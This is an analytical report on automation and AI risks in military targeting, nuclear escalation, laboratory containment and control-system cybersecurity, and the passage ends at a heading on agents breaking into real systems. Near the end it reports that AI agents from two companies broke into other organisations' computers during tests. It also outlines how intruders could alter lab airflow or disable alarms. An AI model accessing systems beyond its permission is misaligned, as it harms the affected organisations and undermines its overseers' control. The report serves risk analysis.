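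The dispute is therefore mostly about missing physical safeguards. There is no good evidence that software targeted the soldiers, or that the gun was selecting targets when it fired. The accident is more relevant to fail-safe design than to automated targeting, because a broken pin should not leave a loaded gun free to turn towards people.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator in the last part of an attack. Both sides have responded with drones that can guide themselves to the target. The operator picks a target on the video feed, software locks on to its image, and the drone keeps steering towards it even if the link fails. The Pentagon would probably classify such a drone as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. But the operator cannot abort the attack after the link fails, even if a civilian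 appears or the software locks on to something else.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Letting drones find targets on their own appears to be much harder. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. Neither figure comes from a published trial. The two are compatible because following a vehicle that a person has pointed out is easier than finding a hidden one.

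The same article says that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one American corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. Maven may have improved since then. These rates also don't measure how many wrong identifications a person would catch before an attack.

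### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses software called the Gospel to help produce targets faster. Reports about a second system, Lavender, are disputed. In April 2024 the magazine +972 cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. The army had reportedly checked a sample and found that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

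If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It has not published error rates, so outsiders cannot check either account.

### The school in Minab

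On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials reported at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12, according to Military Times. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's walls.

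The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation, but officials described them to Bloomberg, whose account appears in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site.

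AI was part of the wider process. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, then helps staff to classify targets, rank them and plan attacks. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to rank targets and draft legal justifications. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many teams would have worked in parallel, so this average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

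It is less clear how much AI contributed to the error. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed the rushed schedule and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. That finding concerns American conduct and does not depend on the software's role.

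No public evidence shows that an AI system chose to attack the school on its own, and the regional commander has said that humans made the final decisions. The allegation that staff expected too much of the software is plausible but comes from unnamed officials. If it is true, Minab resembles the Tornado case, because each person may have assumed that an earlier step had checked the target. Palantir has reportedly since built tools to look for such inconsistencies.

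### From a conventional error to a nuclear crisis

None of these errors led to nuclear use, and it is not obvious how most of them could have. A conventional error is more dangerous when the target also has a nuclear role. Drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and in June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases. Those bombers fire conventional missiles at Ukraine but also belong to Russia's nuclear forces. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones used in the June attack lost their signal and used AI to continue along a preplanned route.

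Russia's published nuclear policy lists attacks on sites critical to nuclear retaliation as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. Russia did not use them after either attack, so a strike on such a target does not automatically cause nuclear escalation. But these were deliberate attacks by a state without nuclear weapons. Target-recognition software could cause a similar attack by mistake, because it may identify a radar from its shape or signals without identifying it as part of a nuclear warning system. If the attacker were the United States, Russian leaders might think the attack was meant to disable their warning system before a nuclear strike.

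Another danger is that opposing sides' automated systems could react to each other faster than people can understand what is happening. Something similar happened on a small scale in the third Patriot incident in 2003, when a Patriot radar tracked a friendly aircraft and the pilot took this as a threat and attacked. In that case, people made the final decision and both parties were on the same side. Enemies would have less reason to assume a mistake and fewer ways to resolve it afterwards.

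A launch caused by a malfunction can also look deliberate, because a radar crew can see that a missile is coming but not why it was launched. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, faced this problem in 2022.

### India's accidental missile launch

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian cruise missile, very probably a BrahMos, flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged property but hurt nobody. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) pieces together the flight from official statements:

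| Pakistani time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:43:43 | Pakistan's air force detects a fast object over India |
| 18:46:45 | The missile crosses the border |
| 18:50:29 | The missile crashes 124 km inside Pakistan |

Pakistan tracked the missile for less than seven minutes. It appears to have had no self-destruct mechanism, so India could not have stopped it after launch. Pakistan may not have tracked it accurately, since Indian officials said it had taken off about 175 km from where Pakistan first reported it.

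*India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) reports that India initially blamed the accidental launch on a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. India later blamed human error. The Federation of American Scientists points out that India had a financial reason to prefer the second explanation, because it had just agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million.

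More details came out in court after the air force dismissed three officers. *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, an Economic Times report reposted by The Defence Space, gives the air force's version. A convoy was about to move missiles as part of an inspection, and its commander failed to make sure that crews had disconnected the missiles' "combat connectors". The commander of a Mobile Autonomous Launcher then committed "an unsafe act of launching", and the crew did not stop him. In this account, the launcher did not fire by itself.

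Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, one of the dismissed officers, disputes this account. He says that two other officers ignored on-screen warnings, including a bright red one about firing a live weapon. He also argues that he had no specific duty to connect or disconnect the missiles, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). The air force denies his claims. Both sides have an interest in the outcome and the inquiry's full report is secret, so why anyone took the final step remains unclear. If Sharma is right about the warnings, the software detected the danger but did not block the launch.

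India then handled the accident badly. It took two days to make a public statement, and Pakistani officials said it did not use the military hotline. Pakistan stopped military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and reportedly put frontline air bases on high alert until 14 March. Sameer Lalwani, writing for the US Institute of Peace, cites reports that Pakistan also prepared a retaliatory strike but held back.

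Several things helped to prevent escalation. There was only one missile, it carried no warhead, and it landed away from any important site. The two countries had kept a ceasefire for just over a year. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* notes that Pakistan's military also publicly called the missile "certainly unarmed" and did not accuse India of any particular intention. But Pakistan could only be sure that the missile was unarmed after it crashed. During the flight, Pakistani officers had to judge it from its path and the political situation.

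Pakistan showed restraint, but many of the Pakistani strategists whom the Atlantic Council interviewed or read thought that India had launched the missile deliberately to see how Pakistan would respond. An Indian government lawyer later told a court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He was defending Sharma's dismissal, so he had a reason to make the accident sound serious.

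The same launch would have been far more dangerous three years earlier. In February 2019 the two countries bombed each other's territory or the area near their disputed border, and India reportedly aimed missiles at targets in Pakistan. During the fighting an Indian air-defence unit shot down one of India's own helicopters, killing all six people on board, which Lalwani attributes to human error and poorly integrated systems. A missile arriving that week would have looked like the attack Pakistan was already expecting, just as the airliner fitted what the Vincennes crew expected.

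Indian media often describe the BrahMos as able to carry nuclear warheads, but American intelligence lists it as conventional and there is no public evidence of a nuclear version. India is moving some of its nuclear missiles into sealed tubes, in which the warhead can stay attached. The missiles then take less time to launch, which would give Pakistan less warning and more reason to keep its own weapons ready.

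### The comparison with the flash crash

People who worry about fast escalation between machines often cite the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the main share indexes, already down, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The official report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that an investment firm had started an automated program to sell futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its selling speed to how much others were trading, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other, which increased the volume of trading and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders handled more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

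The damage came from how the programs' rules interacted, and did not require any program to malfunction. Each rule may have looked reasonable alone. Military systems could have the same problem, and it would be harder to test for because no country will share its software with an enemy for a joint trial. Paul Scharre has called the possible result a "flash war".

The comparison is weaker when it comes to how the crash ended. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. Two armies at war have no equivalent body that can stop both sides at once, and deaths can't be reversed the way trades can.

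Military exchanges are also slower in one respect, because ships, drones and missiles take time to move. The BrahMos was in the air for about seven minutes. This delay is only a partial safeguard, because automated defences could react to a launch before the missile lands, and jamming and cyber-attacks can take effect within seconds.

A simple model shows when speed matters. Suppose each response is *g* times as strong as the action that provoked it, machines take *t* seconds to respond, and people need *T* seconds to notice and stop them. By then the strength of the exchange, compared with the first action, will be:

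*g*^(*T*/*t*)

If people need 60 seconds to react and machines respond every two seconds, the machines will respond 30 times before people can react. The exchange ends up about 17 times as strong as it began if each response is 10% stronger than the last, but falls to about 4% of its starting strength if each is 10% weaker. If machines take 20 seconds, they respond only three times, and a 10% increase each time raises the strength by just a third. These numbers are invented, and real forces do not respond so neatly. But the model suggests that speed is dangerous mainly when the rules make each response stronger than the last, so designers could reduce the risk by capping automatic responses or slowing them down.

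The flash crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can interact in ways their designers did not foresee, but it is a poor guide to how likely this is in war. There is no public record of two opposing forces' automated responses causing a runaway escalation, perhaps because automated response systems are still rare and mostly defensive.

### The case for more autonomy

Some of these failures also support giving machines a larger role. The Vincennes investigators concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the data from his combat system. The system's altitude data were correct, but crew members who expected an attack because of a holiday warning panicked and misread them.

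That argument depends on what rule the machine would have followed. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and the crew had initially labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". An automated system with a rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would probably have shot it down too. The Patriot's broad rules caused this kind of problem in 2003. Machines measured height better than the Vincennes crew did, but they would not necessarily have judged intentions better.

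A stronger argument is that an uncrewed ship or battery could wait for more information because it has no crew to protect. The captain of the Vincennes and the Patriot crew both fired because they believed they were about to be hit. In the Tornado's case, a short delay would probably have been enough to prevent the error. Removing the crew would not help when the weapon protects people nearby, as many air defences do. The Patriot battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles.

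Retaliation can also be less likely when the aircraft shot down has no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided differently if Iran had killed a pilot.

On the other hand, Iran may have been more willing to fire on the Global Hawk because nobody was on board, and commanders may send drones on missions that they would consider too provocative for a crew. The Global Hawk also had human operators on the ground, so the benefit came from removing the crew, which does not require letting a machine choose what to attack. The case for full autonomy is strongest where jamming cuts the link to the operator, but the operator then cannot call off a mistaken attack.

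## How laboratory containment works and how it has failed

High-containment laboratories have several barriers between a pathogen and the outside. Software controls some of them, mainly the airflow, while walls and filters work without it. A software fault therefore matters most where a laboratory relies on moving air to keep pathogens in.

### The layers

The first barrier is usually a biosafety cabinet, an enclosed workbench with its own airflow and filters. The strictest type is a sealed box that staff reach into through built-in gloves. *A Review of Filovirus Work and Facilities* (Smither and Lever, 2012) describes a row of eight at Porton Down, a British defence laboratory that studies Ebola and related viruses. The pressure in these cabinets is more than 200 pascals (Pa) lower than in the room, where it is more than 100 Pa lower than in the corridors. These differences are small compared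 with normal air pressure, which is about 100,000 Pa, but they are enough to keep air flowing inwards.

In many other BSL-4 laboratories, staff wear full-body suits and work at open-fronted cabinets. Clean air supplied to the suit keeps its pressure higher than the room's, so a small tear leaks air out instead of letting viruses in.

The room is the next barrier. Fans extract slightly more air than they supply, which keeps the pressure low, and the exhaust passes through high-efficiency (HEPA) filters. These filters catch particles much smaller than the gaps between their fibres because the particles stick to the fibres as they pass. French BSL-3 cabinets should have filters that stop 99.995% of the particles that are hardest to catch, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in European Containment Level 3 Laboratories* (Pastorino, de Lamballerie and Charrel, 2017). One such filter lets through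 one in 20,000 of these particles, and two in a row would let through about one in 400 million, if both are in place and undamaged.

Before waste leaves the laboratory, Porton Down treats liquids with heat and pressure and puts solids through an autoclave, a steam steriliser with a door at each end. Staff leave through airlocks and showers.

| Layer | What it does | What software typically does |
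|---|---|---|
| Safety cabinet | Separates staff from the pathogen | Monitors airflow and sounds an alarm |
| Suit | Protects staff if a pathogen gets into the room | Monitors the air supply, while staff check for damage |
| Sealed room | Blocks leaks | Nothing |
| Inward airflow | Stops air drifting out through gaps | Adjusts fans and valves |
| Exhaust filters | Trap particles | Monitors the filters and runs the fans |
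| Waste treatment | Kills pathogens before waste leaves | Runs the cycle and can keep the exit door locked until it ends |
| Airlocks | Prevent an open path to the outside | Stops both doors opening at once |

British regulators rank safety measures by how little they depend on staff behaviour. Replacing a dangerous pathogen with a safer one comes first, followed by engineering controls such as safety cabinets, rules and training, warnings, and finally protective clothing. Smither and Lever write that measures near the top generally "fail-to-safe", while those lower down can "fail-to-danger". Inward airflow is an engineering control, but it fits this ranking awkwardly because, unlike a wall, it needs power, working fans and correct pressure readings.

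### Pressure steps in an airtight laboratory

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, has run a BSL-4 laboratory in Berlin since 2018. The pressure falls at each step from the entrance to the room where staff dissect infected animals:

| Room | Pressure compared with outside |
|---|---|
| Outer changing room | −20 Pa |
| Personal shower | −40 Pa |
| Suit room | −80 Pa |
| Decontamination shower | −120 Pa |
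| Cell culture laboratory | −160 Pa |
| Animal room | −200 Pa |
| Necropsy room | −240 Pa |

These pressure steps are meant to make air flow from cleaner rooms towards more contaminated ones. Planners chose the values in 2008 to satisfy regulations, without a separate risk analysis. They also had to keep the doors easy enough to open and the pressures far enough apart for the controllers to manage.

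Kurth, Weber and Reichenbacher (2022), in *Maintaining differential pressure gradients does not increase safety inside modern BSL-4 laboratories*, argue that the steps between airtight rooms add no safety. They begin with leaks. To pass a Canadian test that the laboratory uses, a sealed room that starts at −500 Pa must still be at −250 Pa or lower after 20 minutes. At constant temperature, the pressure of a quantity of air multiplied by its volume stays the same, so the permitted leak into a 60 m³ room is:

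60 × (1 − 99,500 ÷ 99,750) ≈ 0.15 m³ in 20 minutes, or 0.45 m³ an hour

The ventilation moves 900 m³ of air through the same room every hour, 2,000 times as much. With the doors closed, almost no air flows through the gaps, so a pressure step has almost no flow to direct.

The control system cannot detect a leak this small because its airflow controllers can be wrong by 5%, or 45 m³ an hour, which is 100 times the permitted leak. Engineers therefore test the room's airtightness every year.

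When a door opens between a room at −200 Pa and one at −240 Pa, the pressures equalise in less than a second and only 0.024 m³ of air moves into the lower-pressure room. In a computer simulation, a person walking through the doorway dragged about 0.76 m³ of air with them, some 32 times as much, and could drag it the other way, into the higher-pressure room.

Kurth and colleagues then considered a bad accident, in which someone drops a flask containing 10 billion viruses. They used an earlier experiment with bacterial spores to estimate that about 2,000 viruses would float in the air, or 34 per cubic metre. Ventilation changes the air 0.25 times a minute, and they assumed it was 70% effective at first because the air would be unevenly mixed. After five minutes, the number of viruses per cubic metre would be:

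34 × e^(−0.25 × 0.7 × 5) ≈ 14

With the pressure step, someone who left at that point would carry about 10.5 viruses into the next room, compared with 10.9 without it. After 20 minutes, with better mixing, there would be fewer than one virus per cubic metre. Whether ten viruses are negligible depends on the pathogen, but staff in the next room would also be wearing suits.

The comparison is convincing, although one of the other estimates looks too low. For a room with 48 infected guinea pigs, Kurth and colleagues get 7 viruses per cubic metre by treating an hour's emissions as a single release that the ventilation then clears for 20 minutes. But the animals breathe out viruses continuously, so with the same emission and ventilation figures, the concentration would settle at about 32 per cubic metre, and a person would carry about 24 viruses through the door. The pressure step would still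 hardly change the number carried out.

The argument also rests entirely on calculation, not on measurements in a working laboratory. Two of the three authors work at the institute and the third works at an engineering firm, so they may have a practical interest in simpler rules.

If they are right, losing the pressure steps between rooms need not lead to a release, because the walls, filters and suits would still work. Removing the steps might even make the laboratory more reliable, because the control system would no longer have to freeze the airflow settings in both rooms whenever a door opens. It does this now because the rooms' controllers would otherwise react to each other and make the pressures swing.

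Kurth and colleagues would still keep a drop in pressure at the decontamination shower, which marks the edge of the contaminated area, in case a door there leaked. They also insist that air exchange continue. If all ventilation stopped, viruses would stay in the air much longer, though the airtight walls would still help to contain them.

### Why BSL-3 laboratories depend more on their fans

BSL-3 rooms are generally not airtight, so their safety depends more on air flowing in through the gaps. A Chinese standard lets BSL-3 animal rooms leak up to 10% of their volume an hour at −250 Pa. For a 60 m³ room, that is 6 m³ an hour, about 13 times the leak permitted in Berlin. Kurth and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Bennett and others, which found that the speed of the inflow, not the size of the pressure difference, protected against contamination in BSL-3 laboratories. If the fans stop, so does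 the inflow, and contaminated air can drift unfiltered into the corridor.

*The study of biosafety risk identification and analysis for facilities* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the equipment meant to prevent this. Sensors send pressure, temperature and humidity readings to programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that adjust the valves and fans. Workstations display the results, servers store them, and a network connects everything.

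Lv and colleagues analysed failures with event trees, diagrams that start with a fault and branch according to whether each later safeguard works. In the ventilation tree, the air system fails. The controls may neither correct the fault nor sound an alarm, or staff may respond badly to the alarm. In either case, a spill or mishandled sample can then lead to a release. In the power tree, both main supplies and the battery backup fail while someone is handling infectious material.

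A release usually requires several failures at once, but one fault may cause more than one of them. The central control system runs the ventilation and raises the alarm, so a single fault could stop the fans without alerting staff. A gauge at the door that works independently of that system would give staff another way to notice.

The trees contain no probabilities, so they cannot show which failures matter most. The study's conclusions are also inconsistent. Lv and colleagues say that faults in the central control system can affect only laboratory workers, but that major ventilation faults could lead to infections among nearby residents. The control system runs the ventilation, so a long control failure could presumably do the same.

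### Recorded releases and near misses

The best-known failures mostly involved maintenance, waste or power. Several occurred in factories that grew pathogens in bulk. Such factories can release far larger quantities of pathogens than a research laboratory can.

| Event | What failed | Kind of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Exhaust filter | Human | At least 66 deaths |
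| Gerona, Spain, reported in 1987 | Ventilation | Equipment | 28 workers with signs of acute infection |
| Pirbright, England, 2007 | Drain | Equipment, after poor maintenance | Outbreak in farm animals |
| Atlanta, United States, 2007 | Main and backup power | Equipment | No release |
| Fort Detrick, United States, 2018–19 | Waste treatment | Equipment, then human | Wastewater leak and suspension of work |
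| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Disinfection of waste gas | Human | 10,528 people tested positive |

None of these is known to have been a control-system failure. No published investigation has traced a laboratory release to AI or automated control software.

At Sverdlovsk, workers at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The machinery then ran for several hours, and the wind carried spores over the area. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true numbers are unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records. More automation might have helped, since an interlock, a device that blocks an action until a condition is met, could have kept the machinery off while the filter was missing.

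The Spanish case comes closest to a failure of airflow control. *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans* describes how a ventilation failure exposed workers at a veterinary vaccine factory to *Brucella*, bacteria that cause a long-lasting fever. Of the 164 workers studied, 22 had symptoms of acute infection and another six had only a positive blood test. There is no evidence that software was responsible.

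At Pirbright, a damaged pipe leaked partly treated wastewater from a site that handled foot-and-mouth virus. Floodwater and construction vehicles carried contaminated mud towards nearby farms. The virus infected 278 animals, and the authorities culled 1,578. The Health and Safety Executive confirmed in *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) that live virus could have entered the drains. The parliamentary Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills concluded in its *Sixth Report* that the outbreak "almost certainly originated" at the site. The laboratory and the vaccine company there blamed each other, so the exact source remains uncertain. Dhawan and colleagues note that the damage to the drains had long been known.

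The Atlanta failure happened in a new building at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. In June 2007, lightning knocked out the main power, and the backup also failed. GAO reported that the building had no power for about an hour, which shut down the system that keeps the pressure low in its BSL-4 laboratories. The laboratories had not yet opened, so they held no pathogens that could escape. Construction workers had earlier damaged the building's electrical grounding. The two power supplies were not independent barriers, because the same event disabled both.

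The US Army's main laboratory for dangerous infectious diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, relied on a 1953 steam plant to sterilise its wastewater. During a flood in May 2018, pumps pushed floodwater into the plant's old tanks and forced laboratory waste out through cracks, according to KFF Health News' *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways*. Such pumps usually start automatically when water rises, so simple automation may have made the leak worse, even though there was no software error.

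The laboratory switched from heat treatment to a chemical process that depended more on people. The British ranking recommends the opposite. Staff did not follow the new procedures properly, and a spokeswoman told Research Professional News that the new system had "substantially increased the complexity" of the work. In July 2019 the CDC suspended the laboratory's permission to work with dangerous pathogens (Army Times, *The CDC shut down an Army lab*, 2019). It did not fully restore that permission until March 2020. The U.S. Army says that nobody detected infectious agents outside containment areas, which is reassuring but does not prove that none escaped.

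The Lanzhou release affected more people than any of the other five. A factory making *Brucella* vaccines for animals used expired disinfectant in July and August 2019, which left live bacteria in its waste gas. The gas drifted to a veterinary institute and nearby homes. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* reports that 10,528 people had tested positive for antibodies by the end of November 2020. A positive test shows exposure, not necessarily illness, and officials reported no deaths. A ventilation controller could have shown normal readings throughout, because the problem was the disinfectant.

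### Pathogens that leave with people or in vials

Some of the largest outbreaks with a suspected or confirmed laboratory origin involved no failure of the building. In 1955 the American company Cutter Laboratories failed to kill all the poliovirus in some batches of its vaccine. The vaccine paralysed 164 people, including contacts of vaccinated children, and killed ten.

In 1995 an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a mosquito-borne disease, caused at least 100,000 human cases and about 300 deaths in Venezuela and Colombia. The virus matched a strain used in a local laboratory's test materials, which had previously contained live virus. Many investigators suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, though similar outbreaks a few years later cast some doubt on that explanation.

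The influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 resembled strains from around 1950 so closely that someone had probably kept it in a freezer. It may have come from vaccine research, but nobody has established how it reached the public. Better ventilation would not have helped with the contaminated polio vaccine, and it probably would have helped little in the other two cases.

Infected staff can also carry a pathogen out of a laboratory. Dhawan and colleagues count six escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. In Singapore, a student caught SARS from West Nile virus samples accidentally contaminated with the SARS virus. In Taiwan, a researcher at a BSL-4 laboratory cleaned up a leaking waste bag without proper protection and then flew to a conference. One of the Beijing infections spread through families and hospital staff and killed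 the mother of an infected student. Doors and airlocks did not stop these escapes because nobody knew that the people leaving were infected.

### What surveys of infections add

Surveys of laboratory infections mainly find human error, but they reveal little about control-system failures. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found reports of 309 infections and attributed 69.3% of them to procedural errors. Needlesticks caused 7.4% and spills 7.1%, while 9.1% had an unknown cause. Their list of causes has no category for equipment or software, so the totals would not show whether a faulty alarm had led to an infection.

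Most of these infections also had little to do with high containment. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, accounted for half of them, including 109 from one outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. Only three of the 309 involved pathogens in the most dangerous group. The 69.3% figure therefore does not measure the share of BSL-4 accidents caused by human error.

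Other surveys have similar limits. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. It identified needlesticks and ineffective use of protective equipment or containment as major risks, but found that most causes were unknown or under-reported. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* cites earlier work that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined only nine cases, most of them in people with years of experience with pathogens.

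Lv and colleagues cite American data from 2003 to 2009 in which mechanical failures and failures of protection together made up 5.82% of the causes of incidents. This suggests that equipment causes a small share of incidents, but its share of the harm could be larger, because one broken drain or badly treated exhaust can expose a whole district, while a needlestick usually infects one person.

Human and equipment failures also overlap. Someone left the filter out at Sverdlovsk, and managers at Pirbright failed to repair the drains. An investigator could attribute either accident to a person or to equipment, depending on how far back the investigation went.

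The lack of any known release caused by software is only modest evidence that software is safe, because many incidents go unreported. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, attribute this to the lack of mandatory reporting systems. The record is even weaker evidence about AI, because the control systems described above follow preset rules. It also provides little evidence about the risk of deliberate intrusion into a control network.

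### Rules on alarms, power and doors

European law sets general containment levels but leaves much of the engineering to individual countries. Pastorino and colleagues compiled the main expectations for BSL-3 laboratories. Under American and World Health Organization guidance, the air pressure in each zone should be at least 12.5 Pa lower than in the previous one. Staff should be able to see the pressure before they go in, and alarms should warn them if it is wrong.

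Engineers should check the airflow, filters, standby power and interlocked doors at least once a year. They should also regularly test whether sensors, alarms, communications and access controls keep working during a power failure.

A particularly important interlock in BSL-3 rooms reduces or stops the air supply when the control system detects a loss of exhaust. Without it, if the exhaust fans fail while the supply fans keep running, the pressure can rise until air flows out of the laboratory. Spare exhaust fans are little help if a power cut stops them along with the main ones, but Pastorino and colleagues cite criticism that designers often add spares and leave out this interlock.

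Chinese rules require BSL-3 laboratories to have two power sources that switch automatically. Particularly important equipment also needs at least 30 minutes of battery power, and the most critical equipment needs a generator as well. Lv and colleagues recommend simulating a power failure twice a year and regularly simulating a failure of the main fan to check that the standby fan takes over. Such tests are more informative than inspecting each part separately because they can show whether the backups work together.

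Manual override is more complicated because a control that protects people outside may endanger someone inside. A door that stays locked until a decontamination shower finishes keeps contamination in, but it could trap an injured worker. Kurth and colleagues would accept three pressure levels if the door could never open early, which would rule out an emergency exit by that route. They would require a fourth if staff could override the lock and contaminate the suit room. The extra level lets people escape without relying on the door alone to contain the pathogen.

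The annual checks that Pastorino and colleagues list include interlocked doors but not manual control of the fans or valves after a software failure. None of the requirements described here mentions AI, but a change to the building's control sequences may require retesting, and replacing a preset pressure rule with a trained model would be such a change. The retesting requirement is harder to apply to software that keeps adjusting itself, because engineers would have tested only an earlier version.

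International standards do little to fill this gap. ISO 35001, the main standard for managing biological risks, covers risk assessment, training and incident reporting. Garbuglia and colleagues point out that laboratories in some places can get a licence without certification, and that existing standards do not fully cover the building's structure. They cite a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries. Of the 34 African countries with at least one, 32 lacked biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training.

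Garbuglia and colleagues propose an independent international body to audit laboratories. Its inspectors could ask each laboratory to demonstrate that the inflow alarm and the supply cut-off still work when the main control software is down. That test would be useful whether the software follows preset rules or uses AI.

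## Unauthorised access by AI agents to control systems

An AI agent may also get into a control system it was not meant to access. A hacker may use it as a tool to do so, or it may break in while pursuing an unrelated task. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, which made the second possibility much less hypothetical.

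### What is networked in a laboratory

*Cyberbiosecurity in high-containment laboratories* (Crawford, Bobrow and colleagues, 2023) lists the equipment an intruder might reach in laboratories that handle human pathogens but keep no live animals. The building automation system matters most for containment. The most advanced systems control and record ventilation, pressure, temperature and power, and some also monitor who enters. Freezers, incubators, sample inventories, analysis instruments and the vessels that grow vaccine strains can also have network connections. Most safety cabinets had no network connection in 2023, but one manufacturer had announced a model that staff could monitor over Wi-Fi.

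For each item, Crawford and colleagues considered what would happen if an intruder read or altered its data or stopped it working. Altered pressure or airflow could release a pathogen directly or expose a worker, who might then infect others. Failed electronic locks could trap staff inside. A corrupted inventory could lead someone to handle a dangerous sample without proper protection, though the researchers found no public record of a cyber-attack doing this in a high-containment laboratory.

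Each new connection gives an intruder another way in and another thing to disrupt. It can also mean that safeguards no longer fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's fans fail in one year out of 100 and its alarm fails to sound one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the laboratory loses its airflow without warning about once in 10,000 years. An intruder who controls a system that runs both the fans and the alarm can make them fail together, so the alarm adds almost no protection.

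Many research laboratories belong to universities and may share the university's network, so an intrusion elsewhere in the university can spread to the laboratory. An attack can also harm organisations that the attacker did not choose. In 2017 untargeted malware called NotPetya stopped the drug company Merck from making several drugs and vaccines for months, although American stockpiles and other manufacturers met the demand.

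In 2021, hackers gained access to several devices at a structural biology laboratory at the University of Oxford and showed that they could control pumps and pressure and disable a pressure alarm. This is the closest case to a containment failure that Crawford and colleagues cite, although the laboratory was not a high-containment one.

The study identifies what an intruder could affect, but it does not estimate the likelihood of an intrusion or trace each step from a pressure change to an outbreak. The harm would also depend on the laboratory, since BSL-3 rooms rely more on airflow for containment than airtight BSL-4 rooms do.

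### How isolated nuclear command is

Governments keep the layout of their nuclear command networks secret, so outsiders know only part of it. Old equipment provides some of the American system's isolation. GAO reported in 2016 that one part still ran on a 1970s computer with eight-inch floppy disks, which the Air Force later replaced. Consistent with this, Lindsay judged in 2019 that remote access and covert control are extremely difficult, but language-model agents could not yet carry out attacks at that time.

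The isolation is incomplete, however, because technicians have to maintain, update and eventually replace the many separate systems, and newer warning networks take in data from commercial satellites. An intruder who could not send a valid launch order might still corrupt a warning, delay a message or interrupt crews' contact with their missiles, as a badly seated circuit card did in 2010.

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, even though the plant's control network had no internet connection. It probably got in on a portable drive. People designed the worm specifically to attack Natanz, which is not part of a nuclear command system, but the case shows that keeping a network off the internet does not rule out an attack.

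### Agents that broke into real systems

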